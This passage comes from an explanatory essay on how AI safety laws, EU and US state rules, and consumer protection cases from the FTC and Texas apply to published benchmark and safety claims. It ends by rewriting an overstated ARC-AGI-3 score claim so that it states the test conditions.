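| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | A public safety framework and reports of serious incidents |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, and annual independent audits from 2028 |

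Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, a company that offers a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation that includes the testing process and the results. If asked, it must give this documentation to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. Companies that build products on the model are entitled to enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. The public is entitled to a summary of the training data, but not to the test results.

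The Act treats the most capable models as posing "systemic risk" and places further duties on their developers. Under Article 55, these developers must evaluate the models with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make them misbehave. Their documentation must describe the evaluation criteria, the metrics and how they looked for limitations.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet these duties. As NAAIMES notes, an appendix to its safety and security chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. This means the test should support conclusions about the model under test conditions, those conclusions should hold in real conditions, and someone else should be able to get the same result.

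A developer that signs this chapter must also send the AI Office a report on each such model. The report explains how the developer ran and scored the relevant tests and how it elicited the model's abilities. It includes random samples of the model's answers and compares the model's scores with human scores, where these apply, and with scores from other versions of the model and other test settings. The developer must also justify its decision to release the model and describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

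This covers nearly everything in the last row of the table of claims. Stein-Perlman and Mowshowitz have asked Anthropic to publish what would change its mind, and the report includes something close to that. The AI Office receives the full report, but the public gets at most a summary with sensitive material removed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

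California's SB 53 is more useful to ordinary readers because the reports it requires are public. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its stricter duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. When these larger companies release a new model, they must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and explain why.

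The threshold for "catastrophic" is high. The term covers, for example, a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. A summary also doesn't have to include the harness or the number of attempts, so a developer can comply with SB 53 and still leave out much of what a reader needs to judge the result.

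New York and Illinois follow a similar approach. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require independent annual audits of large frontier developers. An auditor who can see the records behind a safety test could find problems that readers of the published report wouldn't notice. But if auditors only check whether a company followed its own safety framework, and the framework doesn't say how to run the tests, a badly run test could pass the audit.

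### Duties of accuracy

AI safety laws have only narrow rules about accuracy. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a company's frontier models or about how the company manages that risk. It exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. New York's attorney general will be able to sue over false statements in the reports that the RAISE Act requires, for up to $1 million for a first violation.

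Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models for answering its requests with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The Act set August 2026 as the start of the Commission's power to fine these developers, and the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A false claim that a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon could therefore break California's law, but an inflated coding score almost certainly wouldn't, because it isn't a statement about catastrophic risk.

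Advertised coding scores fall under ordinary consumer protection law, which covers advertising of every kind. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. Omissions can also be deceptive. The materiality test is much like asking whether a missing fact could change the reader's conclusion, except that it concerns what people buy or do. The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, including tests that prove the claim if the company says it has them.

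Two American cases show how regulators have applied such rules to advertised accuracy. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a generative AI system that summarized patients' condition and treatment. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated and concluded that the company's figures were likely inaccurate. The two sides announced a settlement in September 2024, in which Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine.

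To support such a claim, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error. If the true rate were one in 100,000, the chance of finding none in n summaries would be (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ, which falls below 5% only when n reaches about 300,000. A company that had carefully checked 10,000 summaries and found no severe error could claim only a rate below about 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the advertised limit.

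The settlement mainly requires Pieces to qualify its claims. If the company advertises a metric or benchmark for its AI products, it must either clearly disclose what the metric means and how it calculated it, or have an independent auditor verify the claim. The terms last five years and bind only Pieces, but they show that a regulator considers such disclosures practical for a small company.

The other case concerned Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the tool had been developed to classify academic writing, although the company had said the training material included blog posts and Wikipedia entries. Independent testing found that the tool was 53% accurate on general text, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

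The FTC's final order of August 2025 bars Workado from advertising the effectiveness of such products without competent and reliable evidence, which it must keep. Workado also had to notify customers and report to the agency on its compliance. The FTC imposed no fine in this case either.

Workado based an unrestricted claim on a test of one kind of material, and similar errors are common in launch announcements. "98% accurate on academic writing" might have been defensible, and the last three words would have changed many customers' decisions. Calling a model the best at "software engineering" based on tests in a few programming languages is the same kind of error, though performance usually drops less outside what was tested.

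In the United States, a company can also sue a rival whose false advertising damages its business. EU rules on comparative advertising require an objective comparison of features that are relevant, representative and verifiable. A table row that mixes scores from two harnesses seems open to challenge under that rule, though it is unclear how a court would treat a comparison with an accurate footnote.

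CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had confirmed sending subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. An investigation doesn't establish a violation, and the reported subjects don't include benchmark scores. But claims about how well a safeguard works are often based on tests, so the outcome could affect how companies write about some of their results.

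### Where no rule binds

None of these AI laws requires a company to report the harness, the reasoning effort, the number of runs or the margin of error with a capability score. They also don't require it to test rival models under the same conditions, to search its training data for test questions and publish the result, or to keep a public log of changed scores. SB 53 doesn't require companies to publish capability scores at all.

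Consumer protection law covers part of this gap, but only after a claim has been published. Someone then has to notice the omission, show that it was likely to mislead, and have the time and money to pursue it. Both American cases involved a small company with one product and one striking number. A table with 40 rows and 17 or more footnotes is harder to challenge, especially when every number in it is the true result of some test.

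The law may also discourage specific claims more than vague ones. American courts generally treat broad, unmeasurable boasts as "puffery", which reasonable buyers aren't expected to rely on. OpenAI's description of Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" might well count as puffery, while "99.9% on ARC-AGI-3" is a checkable factual claim. A cautious lawyer could therefore advise a company to keep the boast and drop the number, which would leave readers worse off. Qualifying the number is a better way to reduce the legal risk.

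### The ARC-AGI-3 claim, rewritten

OpenAI's announcement contains the sentence "Astra also saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score." A qualified version could read:

> In tests by ARC Prize, Astra scored up to 99.9% on the unpublished puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's own memory features, and up to 62.7% with the plain interface common to all models.

This is 34 words instead of eight. Each addition prevents a particular misunderstanding:

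| Phrase | What a reader might otherwise conclude |
|---|---|
| "In tests by ARC Prize" | That OpenAI graded its own model |
| "up to" | That this is a typical score, when it is the best of six effort levels |
| "unpublished" | That the model may have practiced on these very games |
| "puzzle games" | That the test covers intelligence in general |
| "with OpenAI's own memory features" | That the score belongs to the model alone |
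| "up to 62.7% with the plain interface common to all models" | That the benchmark has nothing left to measure |

Two of the additions help OpenAI's case. The original sentence didn't mention that someone outside the company ran the test or that the games were unpublished, and such a test is much stronger evidence than a company's own test on public games.

The benchmark's name contains the abbreviation for artificial general intelligence, so a reader could easily take a nearly perfect score to mean that Astra has it. ARC Prize rejects that conclusion. It considers the result meaningful progress but points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. The phrase "puzzle games" conveys most of this qualification without a separate disclaimer.

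The rewritten claim omits the word "saturates." NAAIMES calls a benchmark saturated when it no longer usefully separates high-scoring models. That was nearly true of ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter, but not in the Standard harness, where the leading models' scores were still far apart in November.

The rewritten sentence also omits the effort level for the 99.9%, because effort made too little difference with the Provider Adapter to change anyone's conclusion. Effort matters far more in the Standard harness, but readers can tell from "up to" that 62.7% is the top of a range. The fact that ARC Prize ran each test only once can go in a footnote, since chance is very unlikely to explain a 37-point gap.

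Whether to include the cost is less clear. The 99.9% run cost ARC Prize $18,817. Someone planning to pay for similar work needs that figure, but someone who only wants to know whether a model can learn unfamiliar games doesn't. A link to ARC Prize's results would be enough for both readers, but an announcement that also called Astra economical for such tasks would need to state the cost in the same sentence.

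To include a comparison, the sentence would need the clause "compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same interface" directly after the 62.7%. That was the fair comparison available on launch day.

### Whether anyone reads caveats

A marketing department could object that this effort is wasted because nobody reads caveats, and there is some evidence for that. OpenAI disclosed its special harness in a footnote, but TNW's launch coverage left it out. Most customers will miss a footnote if professional journalists do.

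If readers skip caveats, that is a reason to put the qualification in the claim itself. The rewritten claim does this by giving both scores in one sentence. Anyone who reads that Astra scored 99.9% one way and 62.7% another has understood the most important point, even without knowing what a harness is. The FTC reasons similarly about advertisements, warning in its policy statement on deception that accurate text may not correct a false headline, since reasonable people may read only the headline.

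Qualifications in a release document can also help people who never read it. Journalists, purchasing departments and rival companies read these documents more closely than most customers do, then write their own articles, recommendations and comparison tables. Facts left out of the document can't reach readers this way. TNW corrected its account after looking into the harness, and its readers benefited without opening OpenAI's footnotes.

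Listing too many qualifications can hide the one that matters. Readers may learn to ignore paragraphs that list the temperature, the token limit and the software version. The sentence that states a claim should therefore include only the facts that could change the conclusion, such as the harness, and leave out details like the temperature.

Researchers haven't shown how much writing claims this way improves readers' understanding. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that their own form hasn't yet been proven useful. They propose testing whether people given short and detailed versions of a report can find the test conditions and recognize unsupported claims. A company could run a similar experiment at little cost before a launch by showing some people the eight-word sentence and others the longer one, then asking both groups how Astra would do without OpenAI's memory features.
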